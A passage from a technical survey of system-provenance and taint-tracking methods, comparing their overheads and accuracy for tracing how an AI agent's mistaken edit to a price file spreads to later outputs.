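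The strace results are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of coarse logging in general. A logger inside the kernel doesn't have to stop the program and switch to another process, because the program has already entered the kernel to make a system call. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues cite two such systems, Hi-Fi and Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), with overheads below 4%. Those figures somewhat understate the overhead, because the Hi-Fi measurement leaves out the time to store the log and LPM keeps its database in memory. Agent-Warden's overhead is in the same range, at most 3.5%.

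#### Why starting programs became so slow

Under DataTracker, the machine loaded only 0.8 new programs a second, so each took about 1.25 seconds, compared with less than half a millisecond without it. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely cause is how Pin works. When a process loads a new program, Pin must restart and DataTracker must set up new shadow memory. Pin must then translate the program's start-up code and the libraries it loads. In this test, the program is replaced almost immediately, before Pin can reuse much of what it translated.

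Shell scripts slow down for the same reason, since they start many short-lived programs. Agents often work this way too, running one short command after another. If each of 200 commands in an agent's session took an extra 1.25 seconds to start, the session would last about four minutes longer.

#### What the benchmark leaves out

The comparison skipped UnixBench's two tests of pure computing. The string-handling test had problems with LLVMTrace. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues thought the floating-point test would be of little interest because none of the three tools concentrates on floating-point arithmetic. They acknowledge that system calls take up only a fraction of the running time in many real workloads.

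Leaving out computation makes strace look slower than it would be in much everyday use. Suppose the report process computes for 10 seconds and makes 2,000 system calls. If strace adds 37 µs per call, it would add 0.07 seconds in total, an overhead of less than 1%. A byte-level tracker with a 4× slowdown would add 30 seconds.

### Published slowdowns on larger programs

Other published measurements use whole programs instead of single operations. Yin, Song and colleagues (2007), in *Panorama*, described an early system that followed tagged data through an entire emulated computer. In their tests, four common utilities ran about 20 times slower on average. Kemerlis and colleagues measured libdft on utilities, a database and a web browser, and Long and colleagues tested its 64-bit version, libdft64, on much heavier computing:

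| System | Year | Workload | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 2007 | `curl`, `scp`, `gzip`, `bzip2` | emulated PC | about 20× |
| libdft | 2012 | `tar`, `gzip`, `bzip2`, `scp` | 2.66 GHz Intel Xeon | 1.14× to 6.03× |
| libdft | 2012 | MySQL database tests | same | 3.4× to 3.6× on average |
| libdft | 2012 | Firefox loading four websites | same | 7.1× to 8.2× on average |
| libdft64 | 2025 | SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks | 2.5 GHz Intel i5-12400 | often over 20× |

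Kernel-level logging slows programs far less. The tests of Hi-Fi (2012) and LPM (2015) included building the Linux kernel and simulating a mail server. Even the 11% that CamFlow added to its mail-server test is less than the smallest slowdown in the table.

The gap depends heavily on the workload. When a program spends its time waiting for a disk or network, much of a tracker's work can happen during the wait. When the Apache web server sent 1 KB files over a fast connection, libdft slowed it by 1.64×, but the effect was negligible for files above 100 KB because the network became the limit. With encryption, which keeps the processor busy, libdft still slowed Apache by 1.24× on 1 MB files.

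Kemerlis and colleagues measured their largest slowdown, about 14×, on a JavaScript test in Firefox. Pin alone caused a 3.2× slowdown. Firefox translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, and Pin then has to translate that code again.

The newer tests consist almost entirely of computing, while `tar` mostly reads and writes files, so the table doesn't show that libdft64 is several times slower than the original. Results for Pin alone differ just as much, from 1.17× on the utilities in 2012 to up to 12× on the benchmarks in 2025.

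The same tracker on the same machine can slow some programs far more than others. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a tracker called SelectiveTaint on a range of programs. The tracker added 6% to the running time of `tar` and 1,773% to that of a video encoder. Predicting the effect on an agent's work would therefore require timing the commands that the agent runs.

### Ways to make byte-level tracking faster

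#### Leaving out unnecessary tracking

SelectiveTaint analyses a program before it runs and adds tracking code only to instructions that might handle tagged data. The analysis has to be cautious, because wrongly skipping an instruction could lose a tag. Zhang and colleagues found that it added tracking code to about 70% of instructions on average.

In their tests, SelectiveTaint's average overhead was still 547% on the 17 programs it could handle. The versions it produced of two other programs crashed or failed at run time, and it had not finished analysing PHP or MySQL after 120 hours.

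A tracker can also generate fast paths by keeping two versions of each stretch of code, one with tag updates and one without. The program can run the version without updates if none of the input data is tagged and none of the locations it writes to has an old tag to clear. The tracker has to check the tags first, so this helps only if the check takes less time than the updates it avoids.

#### Moving the work elsewhere

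A program doesn't need the tags to do its own work, so another processor core can calculate them. TaintPipe records the program's path through its code, and separate threads then compute how the tags moved. Zhang and colleagues, citing TaintPipe's own paper, report an average overhead of 164%, or a slowdown of 2.64×. They also report that the results arrived after a delay equal to 290% of the program's running time, which would be almost three minutes for a program that runs for one minute.

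HALF, a Windows system, also divides the work between two processes. The original program fills a buffer with the memory addresses it uses and other details that can't be worked out from the code. A second process reads the buffer and updates the tags.

An ordinary recorder checks whether its buffer is full before it adds each entry. HALF avoids this check by putting a protected page of memory at the end of the buffer. When the program tries to write there, the processor raises an exception and HALF's kernel module supplies a new buffer. In tests of recording alone, HALF was typically two to eight times faster than a standard recorder, and more than 15 times faster on two programs.

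Long and colleagues then used HALF to follow a 10 MB download through six network programs. HALF slowed the programs by 2× to 5×, and libdft64 slowed them much more. In five of the programs, every downloaded byte still had its tag when the program wrote it to disk. This is good evidence that moving the work did not lose tags, at least when a program mostly decrypts and saves a file.

But the second process can fall behind. When Long and colleagues tested the web browser Links, which used eight threads, the analysis was behind at about 18% of the points they checked. This delay matters if a monitor has to stop a file before it leaves the machine, but much less if someone is tracing a mistake the next day.

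Graphics processors can speed up the analysis because they perform many simple calculations at once. FlowMatrix expresses the movement of tags as matrices, which suits this hardware. Zhang and colleagues cite a speed-up of 5.6× over an ordinary processor. FlowMatrix analyzes the run after the program has finished, so this figure does not include the time taken to record it.

#### Recording in hardware

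Many Intel processors can record which way a program goes at each branch, with an overhead of only 2% to 5%. A tracker can't follow tags from this recording alone, because it also needs to know which memory addresses the program used. The program can add those addresses to the recording with a special instruction, but using it frequently slows the program down.

Zhang and colleagues first tried recording everything that SelectiveTaint's analysis identified as relevant. The average overhead was 80%, and the processor produced data faster than memory could store it, so parts of the recording were missing.

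The HardTaint system records only the addresses it can't calculate from others. If a program reads one price and then another stored four bytes after it, HardTaint needs only the first address. This reduced the share of instructions it had to record from about 70% to 11%. The recording lost no data, and the average overhead fell to 9.06%.

That 9% covers only the machine running the program. HardTaint sends the recording over a fast network connection to a second machine, which had 48 processor cores in the tests and finished its analysis an average of 0.58 seconds after the program ended. When Zhang and colleagues loaded the complete recording and worked through it in order, the analysis took more than five times as long as the program took to run. A company with spare servers could use HardTaint as designed, but someone running an agent on a laptop would have to do the analysis on the laptop.

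#### Memory tagging on Arm chips

Some recent Arm processors already store tags in hardware. Their Memory Tagging Extension gives each 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the pointers (stored addresses) to that block. If the two tags differ when the program uses a pointer, the processor reports an error. This catches bugs such as reading past the end of a list.

Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, measured the slowdown from MTE on phones, laptops and servers. Immediate checking slowed benchmark programs by an average factor of 1.02 on Apple's M5 chip, 1.10 on the AmpereOne server chip and 1.56 on the fastest core in Google's Pixel 8 phone. One program took 6.64 times as long on the Pixel 8 core because that core has to finish checking each write before carrying out the next.

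These slowdowns come from checking whether a program is using the right address, not from taint tracking. The hardware does not copy a tag from a price to a total calculated from it. Its 16-byte blocks are also too large to tag neighbouring values separately, so if the report process stored a price and a shift length in the same block, they would have to share a tag. Still, the results suggest that checking small tags in hardware can add fairly little running time, and that the slowdown depends a great deal on the chip's design.

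### When each source needs its own tag

If nobody yet knows which of the agent's 51 edits was wrong, taint tracking needs a separate tag for each edit. This doesn't affect coarse logging, because the graph stores each event and an investigator can choose a starting point later.

In byte-level tracking, using a few tags instead of one adds almost no running time. On the four utilities, libdft's average slowdown was 3.65× with one tag bit per byte and 3.72× with eight. On MySQL and Firefox, libdft ran faster with eight bits because it didn't have to extract single bits from shadow memory.

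The agent's 51 edits would fit in a 64-bit tag, and a modern processor can still combine two such tags in one operation. But the shadow memory would be eight times the size of the data it covers, so it would take up much more of the cache. With more than 64 sources, combining two tags also takes more than one operation.

Skipping tracking where it isn't needed saves less time when there are many sources of tagged data. The tracker can skip a lot of code if the only tagged data is one price, because most of the program never touches it, but it can skip little if every byte of every input has a tag. Fast paths would also help less in that case, because the program would rarely reach a stretch of code with no tagged data.

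Systems that record first and calculate tags elsewhere keep more of their speed advantage, because they record branches and memory addresses, which are the same however many tags the analysis uses. HardTaint normally decides what to record using SelectiveTaint's results, which depend on the chosen sources. But for the four programs that SelectiveTaint could not handle, HardTaint worked without those results, and its overhead was still only 9.6% to 13.7%. The original program should therefore run at close to normal speed even if every input is a source.

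Larger tags would slow HardTaint's analysis, which already runs slower than recording. In the tests, programs produced recordings at about 1.06 GB per second, while the second machine could calculate tags at 0.85 GB per second using 64 threads. If larger tags made that calculation ten times slower, an hour of recording would take more than 12 hours to analyse. HardTaint would also have to store the recording, about 3.8 TB, in the meantime.

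## Granularities between the whole process and the byte

The report process in the running example does three separate jobs. A process-file graph merges them because it has one node for the whole process, and byte-level tracking separates them only by following almost every instruction. Several systems instead split a process's run into pieces, such as the handling of one request, and treat an output as depending only on what the piece that wrote it, or a connected piece, has read.

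### Splitting a process at its main loop

Long-running programs tend to start up, enter a loop that waits for work and handles one item on each pass, and clean up when they exit. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, studied 94 such programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found such a loop in every one. Their system, BEEP, gives each pass through the loop its own node, which they call a unit.

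BEEP doesn't need source code. It works in three stages:

1. It runs the program a few times on typical tasks, recording every pass through every loop and the system calls made inside it.
2. It keeps the loops that make input or output calls and are either outermost or one level further in.
3. It rewrites the program file so that each new pass through one of these loops makes a special system call, which the ordinary audit log then records.

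BEEP kept nine of Firefox's 25,564 loops. The second level of loops matters for programs like the mail reader Pine, whose outermost loop only moves between screens. With that loop alone, every message a user opened during one visit to the inbox would fall into the same unit.

### Links through memory

Splitting a process into units removes false dependencies, but it can also cut real ones. In the Apache web server, one unit accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and a unit in another thread removes and answers it. BEEP has to connect the two units through the memory they share.

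Most shared memory doesn't help identify which units depend on each other. Apache's units also write to a common log buffer, and each one reads the bookkeeping data the previous one left there. If BEEP counted this as a link, each unit would depend on all the earlier ones, and splitting the process into units would make the graph no more precise.

BEEP therefore looks for memory that belongs to a single job. During the practice runs, it monitors the heap, the memory that a program requests while running. It selects instructions that access a different heap object in each unit, provided those objects carry data between units. It rejects any instruction that accesses the same object in more than one unit, which rules out the log buffer. In Apache, 67 instructions could carry data between units, and 31 passed this test. BEEP needed to monitor only two of the 31, because the others revealed the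 same links.

Splitting a process by time alone works less well. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, a user clicked a link in a phishing email and Firefox saved a malicious file. Between opening the page and saving the file, Firefox used 21 harmless connections. The rule from Goel and colleagues' Taser, which splits a process at each network read, lost the path from the file back to the email. BEEP kept the path, in a graph with 23 edges instead of 354.

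### The report process in units

Suppose a programmer rewrites the report process so that it reads each input in the step that uses it:

```
1  for report in [invoice, rota, summary]:
2      read the input file for this report
3      if report is invoice:
4          price_list = the prices just read
5      if report is summary and any price in price_list > 100:
6          add the warning line
7      write the report
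```

The new order already makes the process-file graph slightly more accurate, because the invoice can no longer depend on the staff list or the notes. The graph still falsely links the prices to the rota and the staff list to the summary.

With one unit per pass, the rota's unit has read only the staff list, so both false links disappear. But the summary's unit has read only the notes from disk. Its connection to the prices runs through `price_list`, which the first unit left in memory. The result depends on whether the tracker detects that link:

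| Method | Precision, input-output pairs | Recall, input-output pairs | Outputs flagged from `prices.csv` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-file graph | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% | all three |
| Units, memory link missed | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | invoice |
| Units, memory link found | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% | invoice and summary |

The last row is exact, even though the tracker followed no branches. Once the summary's unit has read the price list, the method treats everything the unit writes afterward as dependent on the prices, including fixed text. Within a unit, the method is as conservative as a process-file graph. It therefore catches control dependences that byte-level tracking misses, but it would also flag a plain copy of the notes if the same unit wrote one after reading the prices.

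BEEP could find or miss the link depending on details that a programmer could easily change. In the program as written, one instruction stores the list in the first unit and another reads it in the third, so both pass the test if the list is on the heap. If the program kept only the highest price in a global variable, BEEP would miss the link because it monitors only the heap. It would also reject the reading instruction if the program checked the list on every pass, because that instruction would access the same object in several units.

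#### How far the test results go

Lee and colleagues tested BEEP by comparing the sizes of its graphs with those of ordinary provenance graphs. They picked 100 files at random from a day's use of a laptop and traced each one backward. The ordinary graphs had 786 edges on average, and BEEP's had 67. They also traced forward from a staged break-in. The ordinary graph contained 348 processes and 512 files, while BEEP's contained four processes and one file.

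The forward trace shows how a smaller graph can omit a real influence. The attacker had edited `.bash_history`, which every new shell then read, so the ordinary graph flagged everything that anyone did in those shells. BEEP put the reading of the history and each later command in separate units, with no link between them. That is usually right, but if the user had pressed the up arrow and rerun a command that the attacker had planted, BEEP would have missed the influence because it monitored no memory links in `bash`.

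Training runs can also leave gaps. Lee and colleagues trained BEEP on progressively smaller sets of tasks for five programs and found little effect on the results. *MPI*, a later paper by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reports a failure in Firefox. Nobody had pressed the "Go back" button during training, and BEEP's trail broke at a page where the user had gone back many times.

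### ProTracer: logging outputs and tagging the rest

BEEP logs every relevant system call, which came to about 1 GB per machine per day in later tests. Ma, Zhang and Xu, in *ProTracer*, keep BEEP's units but log only events with a lasting or outside effect, such as writing a file, sending a message or starting a process. In between, ProTracer keeps a set of tags for the current unit:

- When a new unit begins, ProTracer empties the set, apart from a label for the process itself.
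- When the unit reads a file, ProTracer adds a tag for that file.
- When the unit writes to monitored memory, ProTracer copies the unit's tags there. A unit that reads the memory later gains those tags.
- When the unit writes a file, ProTracer logs the file's name with the unit's tags.

Here is the rewritten report process under these rules, assuming that ProTracer monitors `price_list`. P, S and N stand for the prices, the staff list and the notes, and the table leaves out the process label:

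| Event | Tags on the unit | Tags on `price_list` | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| first unit begins | ∅ | ∅ | |
| reads the prices | {P} | ∅ | |
| stores the price list | {P} | {P} | |
| writes the invoice | {P} | {P} | invoice: {P} |
| second unit begins | ∅ | {P} | |
| reads the staff list | {S} | {P} | |
| writes the rota | {S} | {P} | rota: {S} |
| third unit begins | ∅ | {P} | |
| reads the notes | {N} | {P} | |
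| checks the price list | {N, P} | {P} | |
| writes the summary | {N, P} | {P} | summary: {N, P} |

Emptying the set is what keeps the rota clean. Agent-Warden has no such rule.

Each tag in the log names a file and a time, not everything the file depended on. An investigator who finds the tag for `prices.csv` at 9:05 in the summary's entry looks for the last entry for `prices.csv` before then, which shows that the agent wrote it at 9:00. These short tags keep the sets small and preserve the data's path as well as its source.

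In Ma and colleagues' tests, ProTracer logged about 13 MB a day. When they staged five attacks and traced forward from each, ProTracer and BEEP identified the same sources and processes every time. This agreement shows that ProTracer's shorter log lost little, but ProTracer uses BEEP's units and memory links, so the comparison would miss any mistakes that both systems share.

ProTracer leaves some file operations out of its log, which would matter to someone repairing files. It can safely discard entries about a temporary file if only the process that created the file ever read it. It also stops logging operations on files that a program opens at start-up and keeps open, mostly the program's own logs, because almost every unit writes to them. If a web shop recorded a wrong price in such a log and a billing program totalled the log each night, a forward trace from the web shop would not reach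 the billing program.

Start-up is also a problem for the original report process, which read all three inputs before doing anything else. According to Ma and colleagues, BEEP ignores files that a program reads while starting up, so it could miss the price list. ProTracer logs those reads, but if an investigator assumes that start-up files affect every later unit, the result is the same nine pairs as in the process-file graph.

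### Units that match a person's idea of a task

A single pass through a loop often doesn't correspond to a task. The file-sharing program Transmission wakes up once a second, so one download is split into thousands of units. In Firefox, scrolling a page or moving the mouse also creates units. When Ma and colleagues recorded five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs, BEEP's graph had thousands of nodes.

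The MPI system lets a programmer divide a process's execution into units by marking data structures in the source code. In the text editor Vim, the programmer marks the variable that points to the file on screen and the field that holds the file's full path. A new unit begins when the variable points to a file with a different path. The programmer also marks Vim's internal clipboard as a channel between units. If someone edits a price list and a staff list in one Vim session, the saved staff list depends on the price list only if the person copied something across.

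Multithreaded programs need another kind of mark. Firefox passes parts of a tab's work to threads that fetch data or decode images. The programmer marks the data structure that represents a piece of this work, and MPI labels that work with the identity of its tab.

Firefox has about 8 million lines of code but needed only 36 marks for the compiler to find 6,867 places to add logging. Across the programs Ma and colleagues examined, their practice runs had reached fewer than 20% of such places, so a method based on practice runs alone could miss many of them.

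A programmer can define several kinds of unit at once. For a file server that had exposed classified files, the graph had 962 nodes with BEEP's units, 224 with one unit per connection and 78 with one per user. The per-user graph was convenient for working out who had taken what, but it would be poorly suited to repair because it merges everything a user did. If Alice uploaded a wrong price list in the morning and downloaded a staff handbook in the afternoon, her single node would connect the two files.

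*autoMPI*, by Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, automates part of the marking. To find the variable that signals a change of file in Vim, autoMPI compares a run that edits one file with a run that makes the same edit in two files. Functions whose calls differ between the runs probably handle the switch, so autoMPI then searches the code for variables that change in those functions.

On 12 programs, autoMPI found every such variable that people had identified by hand, with an average precision of 72.5%. Precision varied widely between programs. Only 6 of its 58 suggestions for Vim and `bash` together were right, and across all 12 programs 27 of 89 were right, or 30%. A programmer would still have to sort through the list. These percentages describe suggested variables, not dependencies between files, so the 100% recall doesn't mean that the finished tracker catches every real influence. autoMPI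 does not yet find the marks that threads need.

### TRACE: units in repeated outside tests

BEEP, ProTracer and MPI were tested on attacks that their own designers chose. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test, five exercises over four years in which an independent team attacked machines running the system. TRACE sent its graph to three other teams, who used it to detect the attacks as they happened.

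TRACE finds its loops much as BEEP does, but it looks for memory links by analysing the program's code for data structures that several threads share, so it doesn't depend on what ran during training. It also joins the graphs from different machines, using a kernel module to record both ends of each network connection.

Firefox produced far too many memory events in the first exercise. In the next two exercises, TRACE converted matching reads and writes into a single link between units as it processed the log. In the last two, it did the conversion inside Firefox, before anything reached the log, which greatly reduced the slowdown.

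Reviewing all five exercises, Irshad and colleagues found that TRACE had recorded enough evidence to detect more than 80% of the attack stages. This is closer to a measure of recall than anything in the BEEP or ProTracer tests, and the attackers had no reason to make TRACE look good. However, a team can detect an attack stage from a few telling events, whereas repairing the damage requires identifying every affected file. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the recorded dependencies were false.

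### Functions and program objects

Function calls, like loops, can define units. LLVMTrace logs when functions start and end, so events can be grouped by the call they occur in. If a function called `make_rota` reads the staff list and writes the rota, both events fall inside the same call. The grouping fails if `load_inputs` reads all the files and `make_rota` only writes, because connecting the two calls requires knowing what data passed between them, which can't be determined from their start and end times.

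Calls to shared libraries can add similar context. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) records which library calls led to each system call, with an average overhead of 7.0%. This can reveal that a malicious library wrote a file that would otherwise be attributed to a benign program. It helps less with the wrong price, because the same PDF library could write both the invoice and the rota.

*Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* uses the program object as its unit, meaning a variable, list or other structure that the program treats as one thing. TaintDroid's tags on variables and arrays work at about this level. In the original report process, the prices, staff list and notes would probably be three separate objects, each with its own tag. A tracker could then keep the rota separate from the prices even though the process had read everything first, which neither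 loops nor timestamps can do.

Copying 2,000 characters of notes would take one tag update instead of 2,000. But if the programmer stored all three inputs in one large table, they would share a tag and the nine pairs would return. The tracker would still miss the warning line unless it followed branches.

### PalanTír: finer flows without changing the program

Most of these systems depend on modified programs, and Hossain and colleagues saw no sign that software vendors would ship such programs. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes a method for Windows that partly avoids this dependence. The method builds a model of each program's main loop from the program file, then uses the model to divide Windows's existing event logs into units.

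Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022), in *PalanTír*, aim for much finer detail from unmodified Linux programs. They use the branch recording built into many Intel processors, the same feature that HardTaint uses. PalanTír first analyses the program file, looking for instructions that could carry data from an input call to an output call. It summarises their effect on tags one basic block at a time, a basic block being a run of instructions with no branches in the middle. The six instructions in the earlier example reduce to this:

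- ***T*(`total`) = *T*(`price`)**
- ***T*(`shift`) = *T*(`hours`)**
- ***T*(A) = *T*(`hours`)**

While the program runs, the processor records its execution path and Linux's audit system records its system calls. Afterward, PalanTír reconstructs the path and applies the summary for each block the program executed. It then matches the system calls on the path, in order, with those in the audit log and adds the finer dependencies to the graph.

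In Zeng and colleagues' main example, an administrator downloads a batch of software with `wget`, and one package contains a malicious script. An ordinary provenance graph links the script to 101 network requests, whereas PalanTír is meant to keep only the one that delivered it. The team tested PalanTír on four simulated attacks and analysed 15 common applications, some with more than 460,000 lines of source code.

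HardTaint records some memory addresses, but PalanTír must work out from the code where each instruction reads and writes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis commonly produces false positives. PalanTír's summaries describe data flow, and unless they also cover branches, it would miss the price's effect on the warning line, as data-only byte tracking does.

| System | What gets its own node or tags | What it requires | Running-time overhead |
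|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP | one pass through a loop | practice runs, rewritten program files | under 1.4% |
| ProTracer | one pass through a loop | BEEP's changes, a kernel module | under 7% for servers, under 5% for other programs |
| MPI, autoMPI | a task, such as a tab or document | source code, marked data structures | under 1% for most programs |
| TRACE | one pass through a loop | modified programs, a kernel module | 18% by the last exercise |
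| PalanTír | data inside the process | a processor that records branches | 3.7% on applications, 4.5% on benchmarks |

The figures for BEEP and MPI understate their overhead because they cover only the extra work of marking units. Both systems also need a log of system calls, and Linux's standard audit system alone slowed some servers by up to 43% in Ma and colleagues' tests. ProTracer replaces that system with its own, so its figure is closer to the full overhead.

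### Keeping the coarse graph but weakening its edges

MORSE cuts down false dependencies without collecting any extra detail. It uses ordinary system-call logs and reduces the suspicion that passes along each edge. Every file and process has a score for trustworthiness between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as suspicious. When a process with score *s* reads a file with score *x*, the process takes the lower of the two. If the process itself looks benign, Hossain and colleagues apply two more lenient rules:

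- Attenuation, when the process writes to a file: ***x* ← min(*s* + *a*, *x*)**
- Decay, at regular intervals: ***s* ← max(*s*, *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × 0.75)**

Here *a* is a fixed allowance, *d* sets the speed of recovery, and 0.75 is the score that a benign process gradually returns to. Neither the allowance nor the recovery applies to a process running suspicious code.

The quarter-second halving mentioned earlier corresponds to *d* = 0.5. Suppose the report process reads a price list with a score of 0. Its own score starts at 0 and rises to 0.375 after a quarter of a second and about 0.56 after half a second. If the process takes half a second to lay out the invoice, MORSE no longer treats it as suspicious when it writes the file, so the wrong price goes out unmarked.

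Hossain and colleagues report that the two rules made attack graphs 35 times smaller and cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten. Attenuation assumes that malicious data needs a new exploit for each further program in the chain, but programs that are working correctly will pass on a wrong price. After an agent's mistake, scores like these could help someone decide which files to check first, but a high score wouldn't justify skipping a file.

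### One process per command

An agent that starts a new process for each shell command may be dividing its work into useful units. Lee and colleagues note that short programs rarely cause dependence explosion, because the whole run usually serves one purpose. For the same reason, they treat each child process of the remote-login server `sshd` as a single unit. Applying this to agents is an inference from how the trackers work, and none of the tests above checked it.

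In the best case, the agent makes the three reports with three commands:

```
make_invoice prices.csv
make_rota staff.csv
make_summary notes.txt prices.csv
```

A plain process-file graph of these three processes contains exactly the four real pairs. The troublesome link from the prices to the summary is now a file read, which the kernel can log, so nobody has to search for it in memory.

But the three processes share a parent, the software that runs the agent. If the parent reads each command's output and the tracker treats the parent as one node, the second command inherits any taint the first one picked up. The tracker would also need to split the parent at each tool call, and then determine whether the language model carried anything from one call to the next.

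A single command can also do too much. If the agent runs the original report program, the graph is back to nine pairs.

An agent may keep one shell open so that its variables and current folder carry over between commands. It might store a price in a variable, run 20 unrelated commands, and then use `echo` to write the variable to a file. `bash` normally runs `echo` itself, without starting a new process, so the only connection between the price list and the new file is inside the shell's memory. If the tracker treats the shell as one node, it marks everything the shell writes after the first command as dependent on the prices. If it splits the shell at each command, as BEEP does, it has to monitor the variables to find the connection, but BEEP's training selected no memory instructions in `bash`.

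Language servers are harder still. These background programs index a project's source code and answer queries about it, such as where the project uses a function. Giving each query its own unit is easy, but all the units read the same index. BEEP's rules would tend to exclude the index as shared bookkeeping, and the tracker would then miss that a bad edit had changed a later answer. If the tracker counted the index as a link, it would record every answer as depending on every file in the project.

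When an agent changes a database, its command only sends a request to a long-running server, which changes the data. Many servers handle each connection in a separate process or thread, but the connections all read and write the same table files. If the agent changes one price in a table of 10,000 products, a graph with one node per file links that change to every later query on the table, including those that never touch the product. Tracking smaller units of execution can't remove these false links, because they pass through the file. The tracker would need to tag individual rows.

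## Recording cheaply and tracking bytes later, during replay

Most of what a computer does never leads to an investigation, so tracking every byte as programs run wastes nearly all of the effort. With record and replay, the machine saves only enough information to repeat each run exactly. If someone later finds a bad file, an investigator repeats the relevant runs under a byte-level tracker.

### What a recording has to contain

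If a processor starts with the same memory and executes the same instructions, it gets the same results. Two runs of a program differ only when something different reaches them from outside, so a recorder can ignore the computation and save what came in. Devecsery, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Eidetic Systems*, describe a recorder called Arnold, built into a modified Linux kernel, that saves:

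- the order and results of system calls, including the data that `read` put in memory
- each signal (an interruption from the kernel or another process) and the moment it arrived
- the answers to requests for the time
- the order in which threads took locks or otherwise coordinated with each other

For the report process, the recorder saves the contents of the three input files, the time returned to the PDF software, and a few short results such as the number of bytes each `write` accepted. It doesn't save the steps that turned prices into an invoice, because replay will repeat them.

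During replay, the recorder supplies the saved results instead of carrying out the system calls. If the report process emailed the invoice to a customer, the replay won't email it again. The PDFs also get their original creation times, because the program receives the recorded time when it reads the clock.

A tracker such as Pin complicates replay because it makes its own system calls and uses its own memory. Arnold recognises Pin's calls and lets them run normally, and it prevents Pin from using memory addresses that the program will need.

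Suppose byte-level tracking makes a program run 20 times slower, recording adds 3% to its running time, and answering a later question requires replaying 6% of the work with tracking on. Live tracking would add 190 hours to 10 hours of computing. Recording would add 18 minutes, and the replay would take about 12 hours of processor time.

The investigator can also choose the tags after the run. If one of the agent's 51 edits turns out to be wrong, the investigator can tag only that edit during replay. If the result leads to a new question, the investigator can replay the same run with different tags.

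### Arnold

Arnold divides a machine's activity into replay groups, which it can replay separately. It starts a new group whenever a process loads a new program, and it keeps processes that share memory in the same group. An agent that runs each shell command as a new program would therefore produce a separate group for each command.

A graph records which group wrote the bytes that another group read. To trace forward, Arnold replays the group that read the bad data, finds which of its outputs carry the tag, looks up which groups read those outputs, and repeats these steps for each of them.

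The investigator also chooses what counts as an influence. Arnold offers four rules, which Devecsery and colleagues call linkage functions. The narrowest follows only copies, and the other three successively add arithmetic, table lookups and branches.

If the investigator doesn't choose a rule for a backward search, Arnold first tracks only copies and tries a broader rule only if it finds nothing. This can miss a real influence. In the running example, a search back from the whole of `summary.txt` would find the copied notes and stop before trying the rule that could connect the warning line to the prices.

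#### One wrong citation

Devecsery and colleagues tested Arnold on a mistake similar to the agent's wrong price. A user had put an incorrect citation in a bibliography file shared by several papers and wanted to know what else it had affected.

Arnold traced the incorrect citation to the finished papers, a second bibliography into which the user had pasted it, and a shortened bibliography produced by a script. It also found that the user had emailed a paper containing the citation. Arnold correctly left out other papers that were compiled with the same bibliography but didn't use that citation, whereas a process-file graph would have flagged them.

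Devecsery and colleagues report no false positives for this search. They don't give a rate of missed dependencies, and their rule included table lookups but not branches. A backward search from the printed citation found the web page the citation came from, along with four false positives: a font, a format file and two software libraries.

| | Original activity | Plain replay | Replay with minimal Pin tool | Full search |
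|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 96.1 s | 2.2 s | 70.0 s | 209.5 s |
| Forward search | 30.3 s | 1.6 s | 80.4 s | 110.7 s |

Plain replay is fast because it skips the user's thinking time and most disk waits. Pin accounts for much of the remaining time. The forward search adds less to Pin's time than a backward search would, because it tags only the citation rather than every input that might matter.

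The backward search also had to follow information through a person, who had read the web page and typed the citation into an editor. Arnold does this by comparing typed text with what was on the screen at about the same time. Devecsery and colleagues treat such matches as the weakest kind of evidence, since this matching can miss real links and report false ones.

#### What Arnold costs

Four of the researchers recorded their own workstations for 16 to 25 days, and Arnold stored 0.8 to 2.6 GB a day for each. It saves space by copying a file's contents only when a program reads them, since replay can regenerate anything that programs wrote but never read.

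With one disk, Arnold added less than 12% to the running time of all but two of the test workloads. The worst case was downloading a large collection of source code, which took about twice as long because Arnold saved all the data as network input and the program saved it again as files. Putting the log on a second disk cut that overhead to 15%.

### PROV2R and the PANDA emulator

Arnold records processes, while PANDA, the emulator that PROV2R uses, records a whole machine. PANDA saves a snapshot of memory, then everything that reaches the emulated processor from outside: data from devices, data that devices write directly into memory, and hardware interrupts. Replay needs no other files, not even the original disk.

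Stamatogiannakis and colleagues analyse a recording in two passes. The first pass is quick and builds an ordinary provenance graph from the system calls. The investigator uses the graph to pick out the processes of interest and cuts the recording down to the period when they ran. The second pass runs the taint tracker on only that part.

In one of their cases, Alice and Bob edited the same web page. The taint pass located the link that Alice had changed. Bob had deleted a paragraph, which left no new bytes to find, but the deletion appeared as a jump in the tags, where neighbouring bytes in the new page came from positions far apart in the old one.

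In another case, Alice made a PDF from a web page with pictures, and her editor needed to know whether any of the pictures required a licence. The graph linked three images to the PDF. Replaying the conversion once for each image gave these counts of tagged bytes in the PDF:

| Image | Tagged bytes |
|---|---|
| `tree.jpg` | 285,551 |
| `trip.gif` | 149,307 |
| `pentadog.gif` | 285,551 |

Two different pictures are unlikely to contribute exactly the same number of bytes, and the web page also scored 285,551. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues attribute the matching counts to overtainting through table lookups, so the counts are a poor measure of how much each file contributed. The counts did separate the images from the converter's configuration files, which scored zero. But all three images were apparently in the PDF, so the test doesn't show whether the method would give a zero score to a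 picture that the converter opened and then discarded.

Recording made PANDA about 20% slower, but the emulator slows it much more. On the same benchmark, virtual machines that use the processor's virtualization support ran 27 to 32 times faster than PANDA did while recording. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues conclude that PANDA is unsuitable for production systems.

Recording the benchmark produced 2.29 MB of data per second, or roughly 200 GB per day at that rate. The best compression tool tested shrank the recordings by a factor of more than 14.

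### Rain, step by step

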